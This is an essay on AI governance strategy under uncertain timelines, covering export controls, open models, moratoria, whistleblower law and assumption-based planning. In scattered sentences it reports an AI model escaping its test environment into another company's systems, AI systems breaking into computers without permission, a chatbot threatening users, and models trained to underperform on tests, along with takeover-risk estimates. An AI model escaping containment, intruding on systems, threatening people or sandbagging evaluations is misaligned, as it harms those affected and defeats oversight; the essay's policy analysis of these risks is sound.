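Both sides can draw some evidence from events in June 2026. The US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, in what The Next Web calls the first export control aimed at particular AI models. Anthropic could not reliably check the nationality of users of a shared online service, so it switched both models off worldwide. This shows that a company can withdraw a closed model quickly. But a single government order also led to every customer losing access, and Anthropic said other companies' models had the same ability.

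The case for restricting open models depends on whether a model could cause a disaster that defenders could not contain. Most models could not, and for those Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument. For a model that could help an amateur start a pandemic, delaying release is much safer, because a government can allow release later but cannot reverse it. Delay also has lasting disadvantages, since companies that gain customers while their rivals wait may keep them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, in which developers release models openly where they can manage the risks and governments pay for defences. Research on which models' risks can be managed is useful to both camps, while campaigning for or against all open models is useful only if the scenario it assumes comes true.

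### How export controls could backfire

The value of American export controls on advanced chips depends on transformative AI arriving early. Amodei supports the controls because he thinks China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, denying China those chips could be decisive.

If transformative AI arrives in 2035 instead, Chinese companies will have had 13 years to build up their own chip industry in response to the controls. Ord warns in the Forethought essay that China could then end up ahead. He says White House officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls, but they were focused on shorter timelines.

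Suppose the controls do 6 points of good if AI comes early and 4 points of harm if it comes late. They are then worthwhile only if early AI is more than 40% likely. An official who accepts the November forecasts would keep them, while one who accepts Ord's own forecast would have serious doubts. But China has now had four years to respond, and its new factories would remain if the controls were lifted. Some of the harm they would do if AI comes late can therefore no longer be avoided, so the case for keeping the controls is stronger than the case for introducing them was.

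### Cooperate, race or stop?

The same problem affects the choice among three global strategies. Under cooperative development, several companies and countries build AI under shared rules and use it to strengthen their defences. In a race for strategic advantage, the United States and its allies try to build safe, powerful AI first and use their lead to control the dangers. A global moratorium stops AI development above a certain level until people know how to continue safely.

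The best of the three options depends on timelines and on how hard it is to align AI with human intentions. The entries below are rough judgements that assume governments could carry out any of the three.

| | AI within 5 years | AI in 5–20 years | AI in more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Race, or a moratorium if AI is only about a year away | Cooperation | Cooperation |
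| Alignment is moderately hard | Race or moratorium | Cooperation with strict oversight, or a race if rivals refuse | Cooperation |
| Alignment is very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least for the first ten years or so | Cooperation |

If alignment is easy but time is short, misuse and hostile governments are the main dangers, and shared rules may take too long to agree on, which favours racing to develop AI first. If alignment is very hard, winning the race doesn't help, because the winner's AI will be as uncontrollable as anyone else's. If there are decades left, researchers can look for safer kinds of AI while ordinary regulation improves.

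A government that can't tell which scenario it is in should consider how easily it can change strategy later. It can move from cooperation to a race or a moratorium. A race is much harder to abandon, since rivals will have started their own programmes and will not trust an offer to stop. A moratorium that restrains only the most careful companies could be worse than none.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a moratorium but accepts that, even if it worked, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. If AI was never going to advance quickly, the world would take on these harms for no benefit.

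A slowdown can even create the danger that it was meant to prevent. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This is the plan that Alexander describes. Software progress pauses at the edge of an intelligence explosion while the two countries go on building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson works out what would happen if the deal collapsed. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and by the planners' own estimate each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

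- by 2033: 5² = 25 times faster, so that an explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks
- by 2040: 5⁴ = 625 times faster, so that it takes about 14 hours

Someone who thinks that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity without a deal can accept this risk. But if the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented any intelligence explosion, the deal would make the world much more dangerous by supplying the missing computing power.

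Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because a government can add chips later but is unlikely to want to destroy data centres worth trillions of dollars. He isn't sure this approach is safer overall, since secret projects can steal software more easily than hardware. His argument for keeping options open is still a good one for anyone who doubts that a fast takeoff is coming.

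### What a wrong guess costs

Savage's measure of regret gives the size of a loss, but a planner also needs to know whether the loss is permanent.

| Loss | If takeoff is slower than expected | If takeoff is faster than expected | Can it be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | Nobody uses the emergency plans | Retraining schemes and new courses come too late | Partly: skills carry over, but lost years do not come back |
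| Lost credibility | A named year passes and officials stop listening | Officials stop trusting people who promised them decades | Usually, but it can take years |
| Locked-in rules | Emergency limits bind ordinary companies | Laws regulate the wrong products or companies | Sometimes, through new laws; new factories and market positions remain |
| Missed window | Late starts on export industries, competition or training | No tested way to slow companies when they automate research | Often in a slow takeoff, probably never in a fast one |

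The loss of credibility that Ord warned about could begin in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. Forecasters can reduce the damage by always giving a range of years, although journalists may still print only the earliest.

Rules are harder to correct. The Centre for Future Generations warns that the EU's AI Act may have committed officials to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops, and that amending it will be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the categories that laws use. If a law treats all insurance software as high-risk, a program that only reads scanned forms is subject to the same requirements as one that rejects claims, and companies will organise their products around the distinction. Legislators can change the rule, but they have to find the time and persuade the companies that have adapted to it.

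Of the four losses, the missed window depends most on how fast AI advances. In a slow takeoff, a country that starts training AI experts five years late will have fewer of them for a while but can then catch up. In a fast takeoff, a government may not notice that the time to act has come. The AI Futures Project warns that if officials wait for AI to take over all the coding at a company before acting, they may still be arguing about whether it has happened when AI passes more dangerous milestones.

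## Is research that suits every scenario worth less?

A wrong bet can cost years of work, or lock in a rule that nobody can easily undo, so many researchers would rather work on measures that help in every scenario. Critics can reply that everyone accepts these measures only because they ask so little. There are three arguments for this charge:

- If everyone already agrees on a measure, somebody is probably working on it. One more paper in favour of protecting whistleblowers adds very little.
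- A measure that suits every scenario has to be mild enough for the least alarming one. If AI is on course to take power from people, a duty to publish safety reports will leave a good record of the disaster without preventing it.
- People with opposite expectations can often agree only by leaving out the details. "Governments should build capacity" commits nobody to a budget or a legal power, so an official with a decision to make learns nothing from it.

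In the earlier funding example, robust work had an expected value of 5 and the fast-takeoff bet 4.6, but crowding can reverse that ranking for the next researcher. Suppose one researcher working alone would produce those values, and each group's total value grows with the square root of its size. If 100 people do robust work and four prepare for a fast takeoff, one more person would add about 0.25 by doing robust work, 5 × (√101 − √100), and about 1.1 by preparing for a fast takeoff, 4.6 × (√5 − √4), which is more than four times as much.

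This calculation assumes that the 100 people all work on the same question and that their work leads to something. Neither is true for most of the agreed measures.

### What happened to the measures everyone supports?

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that even the "easy" policies that rival camps agree on would be very hard to put into practice. Events in Washington have so far proved them right.

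Whistleblower protection is a good example, since it appears on all four of the lists compared earlier. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and a Democratic colleague offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. The proposal was still not law in late August. Even existing laws can be precarious. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Congress extended the main law on sharing information about cyberattacks only until 11 December.

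| Measure | Progress since early 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal protection for AI whistleblowers | Bill in May 2025, amendment in June 2026 | Not law by late August 2026 |
| Legal basis and more money for CAISI | Unanimous committee vote in June 2026 | No statute and no 2027 budget yet |
| Federal reporting of large training runs | Government dropped the Biden-era rule | No replacement, though the FRONTIER Act is before Congress |
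| Federal evaluation of advanced models | Two senators introduced a bill | Little chance of passing, according to Winter and Bullock |
| Sharing of information on cyberattacks | Short extension in September 2026 | Expires on 11 December |
| Published safety frameworks | Laws in California and New York | California's applies now, New York's from January |
| Independent auditors | Voluntary accord and two California laws | No federal requirement |

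The states have done better, but sometimes by weakening a measure. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments to California's law narrowed the group of employees it protects.

A bill can fail for reasons that more research would not change. Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in September 2026, and another paper would probably not have changed their minds. But missing research did delay decisions about CAISI. According to Roll Call, the bill's sponsor withdrew two amendments, one for a bigger budget and one that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. He said that the right budget and the right number of experts were not yet clear. IFP's costing came to $84 million, while NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, planned an increase from $11 million to $28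 million, roughly in line with the president's request. Research into which tests CAISI must run, and how many experts each test takes, could help resolve the difference.

More openings of this kind are coming. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to decide what to put in the next versions.

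### Are the agreed measures too weak?

A measure that requires little of companies can still require a lot of government. Winter and Bullock, who favor almost unlimited government spending, want agencies to hire more top experts than current rules require, so that the staff are in place before an emergency. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of experts from private companies whom the government could call up. Congress has funded nothing close to this, so it is too early to call the measures weak based on their results so far.

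They admit that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Bullock (2026) also concedes that their approach does not go far enough for people who are confident that strict rules would do more good than harm, though he thinks such people should still prefer it to the status quo.

In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht went further. He supported transparency rules and whistleblower protections, but argued that no policy can solve the biggest problems if it ignores the technical details of advanced AI. He also thought small requests were bad politics, because anyone who wants to lead on the issue needs a solution as large as the problem. Politicians may also doubt a warning that AI is the riskiest invention in history if the proposed answer is a reporting requirement.

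The evidence on this political point is mixed. California's governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later, which suggests that modest bills pass more easily. But in Washington, modest bills have stalled too. Years of modest proposals also did not stop senators from considering bigger ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous models. A string of accidents that summer probably did more to make this draft possible than researchers' proposals did.

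Votes also limit how ambitious a federal law can be. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member votes. The Democrats don't have enough seats for either. President Trump can still veto bills, and according to Lau and colleagues, he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September. Until January 2029, a measure that both parties can accept has an advantage over a stronger one that only one party supports.

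The charge of weakness is most convincing to people who think AI will take over unless somebody prevents it. In the joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* authors wrote that they expect every method of control except alignment to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. If they are right, the public could read an accurate report about a dangerous system and still have no way to stop the system.

In the AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed takeoff, the risk of takeover was 75%, and regulation could cut it to 40%. If transparency alone gives a 10% chance that a government will regulate in time, it lowers the risk by 3.5 percentage points, to 71.5%. Suppose emergency powers alone also give a 10% chance, because officials would have the authority but not know when to use it. If the two together raise the chance to 50%, they lower the risk by 17.5 points. These percentages are invented,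 but they show how transparency can be well worth having even when it is badly insufficient. Someone who expects takeover by default should still want transparency reports, along with more people working on emergency powers.

Information can also lead companies to act when no law requires it. After the companies disclosed AI break-ins in September 2026 and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) shows that the pause was over by 1 October. The disclosures and the resignation led to a pause of less than two weeks at one company, which would be far too short in a dangerous takeoff.

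### Can a proposal be both precise and robust?

Vagueness is a problem in this field. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examine four milestones that 17 researchers proposed in 2024, including a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint of possible policy responses. They call the milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when they had been reached. For example, a large database of AI risks already existed when the milestones were proposed, so the taxonomy was arguably already complete.

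The details of a whistleblower law, on the other hand, can be precise without depending on any forecast. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an engineer had noticed this danger beforehand and warned a government office. The engineer's protection would depend on the wording of the law:

- Most state laws protect people who report a violation of the law, and a dangerous model may not violate any.
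- California's SB 53 covers certain safety staff, and only for risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.
- Grassley's bill protects a report of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, so it would probably cover the engineer.

Federal law has used that last standard for government employees for decades, so courts know how to apply it. Sayidali and colleagues note that the amendment to the defence bill would also cover contractors. The choice between these texts determines who can safely speak, and a lawyer can compare them without an opinion on when AGI will arrive.

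Rules on what companies may tell one another can be just as precise. Lau and colleagues report that four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies broke competition law by coordinating a slowdown. Winter and Bullock suggest official guidance that would let companies share specified safety information without fear of such lawsuits. In a slow takeoff, such narrow guidance would help companies fix ordinary flaws, and in a fast one it could save weeks. Permission to slow down together would be much riskier, because in a slow takeoff companies could use it to restrict competition.

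Other details depend on the form AI takes. Leicht points out that lawmakers must choose whether to regulate models, finished products or companies, and that the best choice changes with the technology. He doubts that conditional rules solve the problem, because a condition is either too vague to be predictable or specific enough for a developer to cheat, for example by training a model to do badly on a test. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing yet. His objection is much stronger against a definition of "dangerous model" than against rules on hiring, secure storage or the right to report. Researchers who want robust work should therefore be most precise about who does what, and leave technical definitions open to revision.

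### Is it better to wait for evidence?

Research that suits every scenario can also become an excuse for delay, because people can agree on another study more easily than on a restriction. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he said rules should rest on empirical evidence, and several members of Congress had made the same argument. Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can stop people from ever gathering it.

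They argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a full account of why. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than those that spread slowly through society. And a long run of success can hide the risk of a rare disaster, as the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights did before it broke apart on its tenth.

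Companies also have legal reasons to avoid collecting evidence. Lawyers often advise engineers not to write down dangers, since a court may later use the document against the company. If a law required every large developer to document its risks and let courts compare developers' documents, a company with poor records would look worse than its rivals.

Casper and colleagues compare the calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because doctors already had strong evidence then that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence for an AI catastrophe is still mostly indirect. People who ask for more evidence may be right that there isn't enough.

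Casper and colleagues make a more useful distinction between two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation governs how they do it, like a nutrition label requirement. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. They list 15 process measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had fully adopted one of these, a government testing institute, while the EU had adopted nine and parts of five others.

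This narrows the dispute considerably. Rishi Bommasani, one of the 17 researchers whose milestones they criticise, later helped write the California report that recommended several of these process measures. Both sides now want rules that produce evidence. They still disagree about how much evidence a government should need before restricting development, and process rules do not settle that. In a fast takeoff, convincing evidence might arrive too late to use. In October the White House set up a task force whose head promised an assessment of AI's risks within 120 days, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is quick for a government, but it is about a third of a one-year takeoff.

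### When rivals agree on a forecast

Rival camps can agree and still be wrong. In a joint statement in November 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well as the best of them, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would be unable to discover new science independently.

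Eleven months later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers must grow with their size. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected a different answer. The forecast about new science looks poor more than two years before its date, though a strict reader could object that mathematics needs no laboratory and that people may have chosen the problems.

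The forecast about strong AGI could still come true, but at least one signatory has largely abandoned it. Eli Lifland's median was 2035 when he signed the statement, but in November 2026 he and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The two camps had also agreed on the forecast for very different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expected strong AGI to need long experience in the real world, while the *AI 2027* team wrote that they agreed "only barely". A reader who took the agreement as a sign of safety would have given it too much weight.

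One shared forecast has held up better. According to the statement, AI might master most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on that test with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

The shared policies have aged much better than the forecasts about AGI and science, and none of them depended on AGI arriving after 2029. The signatories wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and in 2026 several systems broke into computers without permission. They wanted governments to employ people who understand AI, and officials badly needed such people when Mythos appeared. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which matters more now that METR has estimated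 how much AI is speeding up research inside one company.

The policies' timing has held up less well. The statement set no deadlines, and a minister who believed its forecasts could reasonably have planned to hire experts by 2028. It also included no way to slow development in an emergency, something AI companies' employees were requesting eight months later. The rule against letting AI run important systems will also be harder to keep if companies hand their research over to AI in 2027.

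A researcher can test a shared recommendation by asking whether it still makes sense without the shared forecast. Whistleblower protection does, but a ten-year programme to train officials does not, even if everyone at the workshop would have supported it.

### When should a researcher choose robust work?

Robust work is the better choice for a researcher when most of these conditions hold:

- A decision is waiting for something that research can supply, such as a budget estimate or a legal text, and not only for votes.
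- Few other people are working on that exact question, even if many work on the general topic.
- A first version would be useful within months, and would keep its value if AI took decades.
- The researcher's probabilities do not clearly favour one scenario, or the researcher has no special skill that a particular bet needs.
- Other people are already covering the important bets.

The last condition matters because a whole organisation can share the same preference. Bullock says the Institute for Law & AI, where he works, usually chooses projects by asking what would preserve the most options for government. This is a sensible rule for one institute, but if every institute followed it, nobody would prepare the emergency measures that matter most in a fast takeoff.

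Someone who thinks AI takeover is likely by default and knows how to design or enforce a slowdown should usually work on a slowdown instead. A lawyer without those skills who is free in December 2026 could do more good by drafting a whistleblower clause and a better rule on CAISI's expert hires, then sending both to the sponsors before they reintroduce their bills.

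## How should a research agenda state its premises?

Even robust work depends on some assumptions about AI, and a bet depends on them much more. Researchers can save their readers a lot of trouble by writing these assumptions down. Dafoe did so in 2018, so readers could tell which parts of his agenda to drop when language models arrived. The first draft of the EU's AI Act assumed that developers know what customers will do with their systems, but legislators discovered how much depended on this assumption only after negotiations had begun.

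### Finding the assumptions that matter

RAND developed a method for finding such assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, just as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

1. List the assumptions about the future behind a plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The plan would have to change a lot if a load-bearing assumption were false, and a plausible event could make a vulnerable one false within the period the plan covers.
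3. Choose signposts that would show that one of these assumptions is weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption likelier to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the last three steps with the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The weather forecast is a signpost. Repairing an unreliable car beforehand is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedge.

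An assumption can matter a lot to an organisation without being load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces and spent heavily preparing for this, but its doctrine would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. By contrast, the doctrine would have been seriously undermined if American long-range weapons had stopped working. Similarly, someone writing about whistleblower protection may expect AGI by 2030, but if their advice would be the same for 2050, they hardly need to defend the date.

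Planners often fail to write down the assumptions that matter most. Dewar and his colleagues at RAND found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, of which the planners had stated 15. They printed nine as examples and judged that, of those nine, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing.

Dewar and colleagues recommend finding unstated assumptions by looking for choices. "We will stress offensive operations" reveals a belief about future wars, because an army could sensibly do the opposite. A statement like "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" doesn't help, because no army would aim for the opposite. The team also asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and guessing what the Army now did. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and their questions showed which changes they thought could upset the Army's plans. An AI governance team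 could try the same exercise by imagining waking in 2031 and asking whether advanced chips are still scarce, or whether AI now does most AI research.

There is little evidence that the method works, because nobody can count the surprises it has prevented. Dewar's best example is a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. RAND pointed out this assumption, but the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar counts this as a partial success because the company was "not entirely surprised", though it wasn't fully prepared either. A governance team that identifies a weak premise just before a fast takeoff would be in the same position.

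### Four agendas and a bill

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defends at length its premise that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's grows at least 25-fold, because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run models on. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total will grow at roughly AI's pace.

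They put roughly even odds on a software feedback loop, in which AI keeps improving its own software at an accelerating rate, but most of their argument doesn't depend on one. In their conservative case, there is no loop and companies can't make training runs any larger, yet AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They estimate that a century of progress would take about a thousandfold increase, or ten-thousandfold if slow physical experiments hold research back. Growth in the conservative case exceeds even the higher figure by a factor of about a thousand.

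However, both cases assume that AI first matches human researchers, and that extra thinking can largely make up for slow experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the second assumption, since drug trials and tests of economic policy can go only as fast as society allows. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that rapid progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science would raise the average rate of progress across fields. This reply is weak for their purposes, because even rapid progress in mathematics would not by itself create most of the new weapons and industries they want governments to prepare for.

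Because they show their arithmetic, readers can at least check it. One passage gives growth in the conservative case as ten-billion-fold, a thousand times what their table implies, but their conclusion follows from either figure.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, wrote an agenda of about 400 questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. They sort the questions under four scenarios:

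- Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together, and eventually use them.
- The US government races to build superintelligence first.
- Private companies continue with little regulation.
- Rival powers hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

The agenda favours the first of its four scenarios and calls the other three "reckless and dangerous". A table shows which scenarios each of its most important questions would help with, so a reader who expects an American race can quickly find the relevant work.

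Barnett and Scher's four scenarios differ in their politics but not in how the technology develops. An appendix lists the main assumptions, including that AI will go from roughly human-level to superhuman in less than a decade and that alignment is hard. Barnett and Scher say their plans would change if these assumptions were wrong, but they don't say how, and they give no probabilities. None of the scenarios covers a future in which AI spreads over decades.

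Winter and Bullock list four assumptions behind radical optionality, their strategy of preparing governments to regulate later. They don't defend the first, that there is a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, because doing so is beyond the scope of their essay. That is reasonable for such a modest premise, though "real possibility" could mean 2% or 50%. Their fourth assumption, that governments need years to build the necessary capacity, creates a bigger problem, because the plan then also depends on transformative AI not arriving before those years are up. They leave this off the list, although they concede it later in the essay.

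In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and make predictions that could show them wrong. For example, they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They set no date or margin, and admit that the prediction needs to be more precise. The prediction also tests only part of their view. If AI became far better than people at forecasting, they would have to reconsider whether people can easily stay in control of it. But their argument that society adopts technology slowly would still stand, because they say it holds however fast AI methods improve.

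They label their advice better than the others do, marking which of their policies are no-regret and telling governments to be ready to change course on the rest.

As an example of unstated premises, Narayanan and Kapoor cite California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, though it was not a research agenda. They say its opponents included scholars as well as self-interested companies, and that many of the scholars thought the government was overstepping its authority. The official justifications did not convince people who rejected the bill's "unstated premises".

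Following RAND's advice to look for choices uncovers at least one such premise. The bill's $100 million cost threshold would have worked only if dangerous models stayed expensive to train, and DeepSeek's cheap model soon put that in doubt.

The table shows what a reader could still use after rejecting the main premise of each.

| Work | Main premise | Still useful without it | Loses most of its value |
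|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress in under ten years | Letting civil servants use the best AI; hiring skilled people faster | Early rules for settling other star systems |
| Barnett and Scher | AI soon becomes superhuman and is hard to align | Research on computing costs, security and emergency plans | Ways to enforce a moratorium for decades |
| Winter and Bullock | Transformative AI may arrive within ten years | Waiting to override state laws until there is a federal policy | Hiring far more experts than current rules require |
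| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI's effects take decades and people stay in control | Research on risks, early warning systems, whistleblower protection | Promoting open models and a variety of regulators |
| SB 1047 | Dangerous models stay expensive to train (unstated) | Its safety duties, with a new definition of which models they cover | The $100 million limit |

### A short template

Researchers can give readers most of what they need by answering five questions about each premise that is both load-bearing and vulnerable:

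- **Premise.** What does the work assume about the world? One sentence is enough, and it should be possible for the sentence to be false.
- **Probability or range.** How likely is it, and when did the authors make that estimate?
- **Test date.** By when should evidence settle the matter?
- **What remains.** Which results should readers keep if the premise fails, and which should they discard?
- **Change of mind.** What observation would persuade the authors that they were wrong?

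Some premises can't have a test date. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the risk of nuclear war with the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More measurements settled the asteroid question, but no observation made today can settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years. For a premise like that, researchers can only set a date to review their estimate.

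Three or four premises are usually enough. If the list gets too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest dropping those with the lowest risk, which is roughly their importance multiplied by their chance of failing. But they warn against cutting too early, because the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once looked unlikely enough to leave out.

### One question, before and after

Barnett and Scher mark one of their most important questions as helpful in all four scenarios: "What are the trends in compute requirements for frontier AI systems?" Like most research questions, it has no stated premise, but it reflects a choice to study computing power rather than companies' staff or spending. That choice makes most sense if dangerous models need a lot of computing power to train. The question is therefore robust to different kinds of politics, but less so to different kinds of technical progress.

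To make the question more precise, suppose that the first model with some dangerous ability takes 10^27 operations to train. Better methods then reduce the amount needed. Once it has fallen tenfold, a new model with the same ability can slip under the threshold of 10^26 operations in American laws. The time this takes is:

years until the threshold fails = log 10 ÷ log (yearly improvement)

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance has recently fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would last about 25 months. In their scenario without a feedback loop, the fall averages twofold a year and the threshold would last 40 months. With a feedback loop, the fall averages eightfold a year and the threshold would last 13 months.

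A researcher could now rewrite the question using the template and add RAND's two kinds of action. The probability below is invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How long will a threshold of 10^26 operations cover models with a given dangerous ability? |
| Premise | The computing power needed falls two- to fourfold a year, so the threshold lasts 20 to 40 months |
| Probability | 70% for the period to the end of 2028, estimated in December 2026 |
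| Test date | A measurement every six months and a final result in January 2029 |
| What remains | Keep the measurements and the data on who owns chips; discard the advice on when to revise the threshold |
| Change of mind | Two measurements in a row above sixfold a year |
| Shaping action | Help companies protect their training methods, so that improvements spread more slowly |
| Hedging action | Draft a definition based on a company's spending, ready to replace the threshold |

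An official who reads the new version learns that legislators should start on a revision well before 20 months have passed. A sceptic can also dispute the specific figure of 70%. Someone who accepts the November forecast that AI will probably automate AI research in 2027 would call it much too high, because automated researchers would find better methods faster. That reader should start with the spending-based definition.

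### What it costs to be open

Some readers will stop reading at a premise they reject. Barnett and Scher write in their abstract that the default path has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. An official who finds that absurd may never reach their questions about the cost of running AI models, though those questions would be useful anyway. Winter and Bullock avoid this problem by asking readers to accept very little, but they give a doubtful reader no reason to think that transformative AI is coming.

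Some premises are also awkward for the people who hold them. The Army's planners avoided writing down their assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years. Dewar and his colleagues take no position on whether such assumptions should stay hidden, but they advise planners to review them occasionally, in private if necessary. A ministry team that assumes its minister will stay in office, or an AI company team that assumes its employer will stay ahead, may have to review that assumption in the same way.

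That is a poor reason to hide premises in published work, especially work that asks governments to restrict people. If Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the debate over SB 1047 is right, leaving the premises out did not protect the bill from people who rejected them. It is better to start with the findings that don't depend on the premise, then state the premise, then present the findings that do.

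Stated premises also go out of date. According to RAND's summary of *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Even a careful probability for 2027 in an agenda from early 2025 could mislead someone who reads it now, so authors should date every estimate and say when they will revise it.

Readers are particularly likely to misunderstand a forecast given as a single year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told one detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would come. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later (Lifland's was 2031).

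A forecast's most likely year for AGI and its median year differ because AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive decades from now. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 79% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

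The scenario was specific for good reasons. It was meant to avoid the vagueness of most writing about the future and to let people judge years later who had been right. A concrete story also helps readers notice problems that a probability distribution would not bring to mind. But most people who see a title never read the notes. The scenario could have kept its story and added a subtitle such as "one scenario, several years earlier than some of us expect".

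The year in the group's next title, *AI 2040*, is the date to which its proposed international deal would delay superintelligence. The group's November forecast is for a much earlier date, but someone who sees only the two titles could easily conclude that the forecasters now expect superintelligence 13 years later than before.

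## What signs would show which scenario is unfolding?

An agenda with a test date needs something to measure when that date comes. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that a planner chooses in advance because it would make one scenario more likely than another. A good signpost meets three conditions:

- The scenarios predict different values for it.
- Planners can observe it early enough to act.
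- Companies and governments can't easily manipulate it.

Benchmark scores don't meet the first condition, because both camps behind the Asterisk statement had already allowed for AI mastering most benchmarks by 2028. Neither camp therefore had much reason to change its mind when GPT-6.2 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3. Planners can learn more from how quickly scores rise, because in a fast takeoff that rate should keep increasing.

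Counts of computer code fail the third condition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, but if a law depended on the figure, any company could raise or lower it at will.

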